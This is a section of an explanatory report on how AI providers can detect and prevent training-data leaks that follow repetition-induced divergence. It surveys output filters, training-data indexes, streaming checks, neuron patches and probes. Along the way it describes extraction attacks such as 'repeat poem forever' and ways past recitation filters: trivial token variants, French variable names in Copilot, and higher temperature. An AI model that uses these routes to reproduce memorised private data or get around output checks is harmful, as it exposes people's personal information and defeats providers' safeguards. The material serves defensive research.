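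## Checks on the output and changes to the model

Besides filtering prompts, a provider can check the answer, read the model's internal activity, or change the model so that it diverges less or memorises less.

| Method | When it acts | What the provider needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Before the answer | The model's tokenizer | Attempts without repetition |
| Matching against training data | During or after the answer | An index of the training data | Near-copies, if the match must be exact |
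| Watching for the end of a repetition | During the answer | The output tokens | Leaks that don't follow a repetition in the answer |
| Patching the sink neuron | While the model runs | Access to internal activity | Leaks that don't depend on the sink |
| Reading internal activity | While the model runs | Access and known examples of memorised text | Unknown for chatbots |
| Removing duplicates | Before training | A newly trained model | Text memorised after one appearance |

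### Matching answers against training data

The index in *OLMoTrace* is sorted like a dictionary, which makes searching the training data fast. For each position in an answer, the program looks up where the rest of the answer would belong in that order. One of the two neighbouring entries will have the longest match, because entries that begin the same way are sorted together. One lookup per position is enough to find the length of the match, and the program can run all the lookups at once.

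The index for OLMo 2 32B covers 4.6 trillion tokens. It runs on one server with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory, 40 terabytes of solid-state disk and no graphics processor. Its developers wanted to show users where a model's wording might come from, so a leak check would need different settings. For example, the program ends every match at a full stop or line break, and few sentences are 50 tokens long, so it would rarely find a match of that length.

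A much smaller index is enough if the check only needs a yes or no. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, stored 10-token sequences from The Pile in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To store a sequence, a program uses it to calculate several positions in the row and sets those bits to one. To look up a sequence, the program checks whether all of that sequence's bits are one. Sequences can share bits, so the filter sometimes reports a sequence that was never stored, but it never misses one that was.

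The filter took up 40.5 gigabytes when it covered every 10-token sequence in the 800-gigabyte dataset, and 1.6 gigabytes when it covered only sequences that recur. At the same ratios, a filter for OLMo 2's roughly 18 terabytes of training text would need about 900 gigabytes for all sequences or 36 gigabytes for only those that recur.

MemFree decoding checks a filter of stored sequences before the model outputs each token. If a token would complete one of those sequences, the model has to choose another. Rejecting the whole answer and generating a new one is simpler, but a model that assigns a very high probability to a memorised passage may produce it every time.

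### Why near-copies get through

MemFree decoding blocks every exact copy of a stored sequence, but a copy with one token in ten changed can pass the filter. In a 50-token passage that is five changes, few enough for the passage to count as a near-copy under the five-edit limit that Cooper and colleagues use.

When the filter blocked the most probable token, the models often produced a trivial variant, such as "&" for "and", and continued the memorised passage. They had not been instructed to evade the filter. Ippolito and colleagues also tested GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. Copilot stopped partway through a famous function from the video game *Quake*, but completed it when the variable names were in French.

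A check for exact copies misses some passages. Cooper and colleagues found cases where a model could not produce the exact text under their decoding settings but had a probability of over 85% of producing a near-copy.

Looser matching takes more work, so *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage search to find the sources of program code. A small model first turns a code fragment into a vector and retrieves the 100 most similar snippets from a database. Winnowing, an older method of plagiarism detection, then ranks them. It removes spaces and comments, converts every five-character stretch into a number, and keeps the smallest of every four consecutive numbers. Two texts are similar if they share many of the numbers kept. Renaming a variable changes only the numbers near it, so the others still match.

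The researchers tested the two-stage search on 100,000 stored snippets, using fragments cut from those snippets with some names replaced by random strings. The search performed about as well as winnowing alone on 30-token fragments, and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. Because the fragments came from the stored snippets, the test doesn't show how well the search would trace a model's own output.

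A looser rule can also flag text that nobody would consider copied. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their similarity threshold may wrongly count some passages as memorised and miss others.

### Recitation checks in current products

Several companies compare output with known text. GitHub checks Copilot's suggestions and the surrounding code, about 150 characters, against an index of all public repositories on its site. Customers can discard matching suggestions or receive them with a link to the source. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, and it doesn't cover private repositories or code on other sites.

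Google's Gemini service can end an answer with the code RECITATION. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says this means the output may resemble "certain data", while Google Cloud refers to "unauthorized citations". Neither description specifies the data or the length of match that triggers the code. Google advises developers to make the prompt more distinctive and raise the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. If the check looks for close matches, a higher temperature could turn a blocked copy into a near-copy that passes.

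Output checks have false positives too. In the forum thread *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, a developer reports that Gemini stopped while reorganising code the user had supplied. A provider could avoid some of these errors by ignoring matches with text already in the prompt. Another developer got the error when transcribing noisy audio, apparently because the transcript contained long strings such as "na na na". A third found that resending the same prompt may work.

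Microsoft has a filter, on by default, that blocks known text such as song lyrics, recipes and selected web content. Customers who build writing tools must keep it in blocking mode to qualify for Microsoft's legal protection against copyright claims, according to the company's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. A filter designed for copyright may do little for privacy, because a collection of lyrics and recipes would not include, for example, the email signature that ChatGPT leaked.

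### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Many services stream answers, displaying the text as the model generates it. Checking the complete answer before displaying it is safer but slower. In tests described in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without.

A service can compromise by checking an answer in chunks. By default, the system described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* holds back one or more chunks until the check finishes, which adds a short delay. NVIDIA's default settings use 200-token chunks with 50 tokens of context from the previous chunk. That overlap is just enough for the 50-token standard, because a 50-token copy that crosses into a new chunk has at most 49 tokens in the previous one.

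Other settings release the text before checking it. In one Microsoft mode, the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. A 50-token passage of English has roughly 230 characters, so the user could see all of it, and much more, before the answer stops. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels streaming "Fast but Less Safe", and OpenAI's checking software waits for the complete answer by default.

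### Stopping when repetition turns into other text

A provider can also watch for divergence directly. When ChatGPT stopped printing "poem" and began an email signature, the output tokens alone revealed the change. A detector could work in three steps:

1. Measure how long the answer has been repeating, using the streak of matches at each short lag.
2. Start watching for a change once at least 50 tokens in a row have repeated.
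3. Pause the answer if the next ten tokens all break the pattern.

Ten tokens can contain a phone number, so the service would have to hold back the latest ten tokens until the detector had checked them. At the 18 tokens per second that Dropbox measured for GPT-4, this would delay the output by about 0.6 seconds.

A switch from repeated tokens to other text can be harmless, because every successful repetition also ends. A model that writes "hello" 200 times on request may then add a closing sentence, and a table's dividing line is followed by its first row. Google describes Gemini printing long runs of hyphens in such tables. If the prompt gives a number of repetitions, the detector can compare it with the number printed. Otherwise, when the output switches, it is safer to search the new text for training data before releasing it than to end the answer.

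vLLM's repetition rule is simpler because it can stop an answer before the switch, but it would also cut off the 200 greetings. Neither method would have caught Dropbox's two-token attacks, in which the prompt contained all the repetition and the answer began with other text. Garak's divergence probe looks for a similar change during testing, but no provider appears to have documented a live check for it.

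### A patch for the sink neuron

Another option is to prevent the divergence inside the model. A long repetition can activate the neurons that normally create an attention sink at the first token. The patch in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* keeps such a neuron's activation at an ordinary level for all other tokens.

As the model processes the prompt, the patch records the neuron's activity at the second token, which normally has no sink. It copies that value to every later position in the prompt and to each token the model generates. The first token keeps its own value, so the normal sink remains. The published code for Llama 2 changes only one of the model's two sink neurons.

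Yona and colleagues ran five standard tests on three models before and after the patch. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points.

| Test | LLaMA 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
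| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The researchers call these changes negligible. The largest, LLaMA 1's drop on TruthfulQA, is equivalent to 15 of the test's 817 questions. But all five of Mistral's scores fell, by an average of 0.68 points, which may reflect a small but real loss of ability. The tests also contain little long, repetitive text, such as tables and logs, where the patch would have the most effect.

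Because the patch acts on a neuron, it should also work against inputs that activate the neuron without exact repetition. However, Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the patch doesn't fully solve models' difficulty with repeated tokens. A patched model may still miscount long runs, for instance.

### Suppressing endless repetition

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a method for the opposite failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. An attacker can cause this to waste computing time.

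The method records what each layer adds to the model's hidden states while the model is repeating itself. It compares positions one full period apart and identifies the hidden-state entries that change the most. It then scales those entries down in one early layer. The researchers tested it mainly on models that accept both images and text. They triggered repetition with altered images and with text prompts from GCG, a general search program, and LoopLLM, a method designed to cause loops. The table shows the share of answers that looped before and after the change.

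| Model | Altered images | GCG text | LoopLLM text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 92% → 16% | 96% → 56% | 100% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 60% | 32% → 28% |
| LLaVA 7B | 88% → 8% | 76% → 0% | – |

The average reduction is 57 percentage points, while average accuracy on two ordinary tasks fell only from 80.5% to 80%. All the loop rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 prompts per test, so the individual results are uncertain. A simple rule that forbids the model to reuse any earlier sequence of tokens did better, with at most 4% of answers looping, but it would also prevent the model from repeating a line of a chorus.

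The study measured looping and answer length but did not search the answers for training data. A lower loop rate might not reduce leaks. If a model is told to repeat "poem" forever, an endless answer wastes money but reveals nothing. A leak can begin as soon as the repetition stops, so a method that makes the model stop repeating may cause the divergence that precedes a leak.

Zhang and colleagues found that harmless requests involving repetition produced internal patterns much like those of ordinary requests, while uncontrolled repetition stood out in the model's first few layers. This difference could still help with leak detection. Token counts can't separate harmless repetition from uncontrolled repetition, as the row of empty spreadsheet cells showed. The researchers used the patterns to choose where to intervene, and have not tested them as a detector for individual prompts.

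### Recognising memorised text from internal activity

Researchers have also looked for signs of memorisation inside models. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input, on passages that a model has memorised and others that it hasn't. Once trained, the probe doesn't need an index of the training data, and it might detect near-copies as well as exact copies.

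*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) measures such a probe by its AUC, the probability that a memorised passage gets a higher score than one that isn't memorised. The probe reached 0.78 to 0.81 on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.90 to 0.93 on Llama-3.2-1B, where guessing would give 0.5. Even at 0.93, a memorised passage would score lower than one that isn't memorised about 7% of the time. Because leaks are rare, most of the probe's alarms would probably be false.

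A probe may also learn the wrong distinction. If the memorised examples are mostly licences and the others are mostly news, it can score well by recognising licences. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) includes a control for differences unrelated to memorisation. Those differences alone gave an accuracy of about 70% in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral 7B, compared with about 50% for guessing. The full probe was more accurate than the control by an average of 19 percentage points in GPT-2 Medium and 30 in Mistral. In a further test, the gap reached 41 points, but that test used only 30 passages from The Pile.

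Another possible signal is how early in its layers the model becomes confident in its next token. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) converts the hidden states in each layer into token probabilities. Memorised tokens became highly predictable well before the final layer, and in the later layers their probability was often more than 0.5 higher than that of other tokens. But the probabilities of both kinds of token rose sharply towards the end of the network, so the rise is not a sign of memorisation. High confidence is not specific to training data either, because a model is also confident when it copies text from the prompt or prints the twentieth "poem" in a row.

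None of these results shows how well a probe would recognise a leak in a chatbot's divergent answer. A provider could measure this by collecting many such answers, finding the copied passages with an index, and testing the probe on them.

### Removing duplicates from training data

All these checks leave the memorised text in the model. Developers can reduce how much a model memorises by removing duplicates from the training data, because models are much more likely to memorise text that appears there many times. The benefit doesn't depend on how an attacker words the prompt. The later Gemini models, which memorised less for whatever reason, leaked less even though they diverged more often.

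Removing repeated documents doesn't remove all repetition. The same software licence can appear at the top of thousands of different files, and a famous speech can appear in many articles. Training on the same data several times also shows the model each passage more than once. A developer would have to search for repeated passages as well as repeated documents, and decide which passages the model should still learn.

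Ippolito and colleagues warn that removing duplicates may not stop a model from memorising a text it sees only once. Comma, one of the models in the study by Barmina and colleagues, reproduced long passages that it had seen only once.

Differentially private training can guarantee a mathematical limit on how much any one training example affects the finished model. But it makes models worse, and according to Ippolito and colleagues, no leading large language model used it in 2022. Neither method helps with a model already in service unless the provider trains a replacement.

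### Using a prompt flag to trigger an output check

A provider can combine a prompt check that takes little compute with an output check that takes more. The repetition detector examines every prompt. When it flags one, the service still generates an answer but holds it back while searching it for training text, then releases it if there is no long match. Answers to all other prompts stream as usual.

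If the detector flags 0.1% of 10 million prompts, 10,000 answers need the second check. The next table estimates the work for different flag rates if one server like *OLMoTrace*'s checks the answers one at a time, at the measured average of 4.46 seconds each.

| Share of prompts flagged | Answers to check | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 12.4 hours |
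| 1% | 100,000 | 5.2 days |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 516 days |

If the 10 million prompts arrived evenly over one day and 0.1% were flagged, one server could check the flagged answers, while checking every answer would take more than 500 servers. This estimate is rough because divergent answers can be much longer than the 458-token average in that measurement. If checking time grew in proportion to length, one server would need about four and a half days to check 10,000 answers of 4,000 tokens, so keeping up with a day's traffic would take five servers.

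A false flag would only delay the answer, so the provider could set a lower threshold than it would for a filter that rejects prompts, and catch shorter repetitions. With only 10,000 answers to examine, it could also check for near-copies.

The second check would still miss leaks prompted by the opening of a novel or by an ordinary question, because the first stage wouldn't flag those prompts. To catch these leaks, the provider could run a Bloom filter on every answer and send any answer with a long series of matches to the full search.
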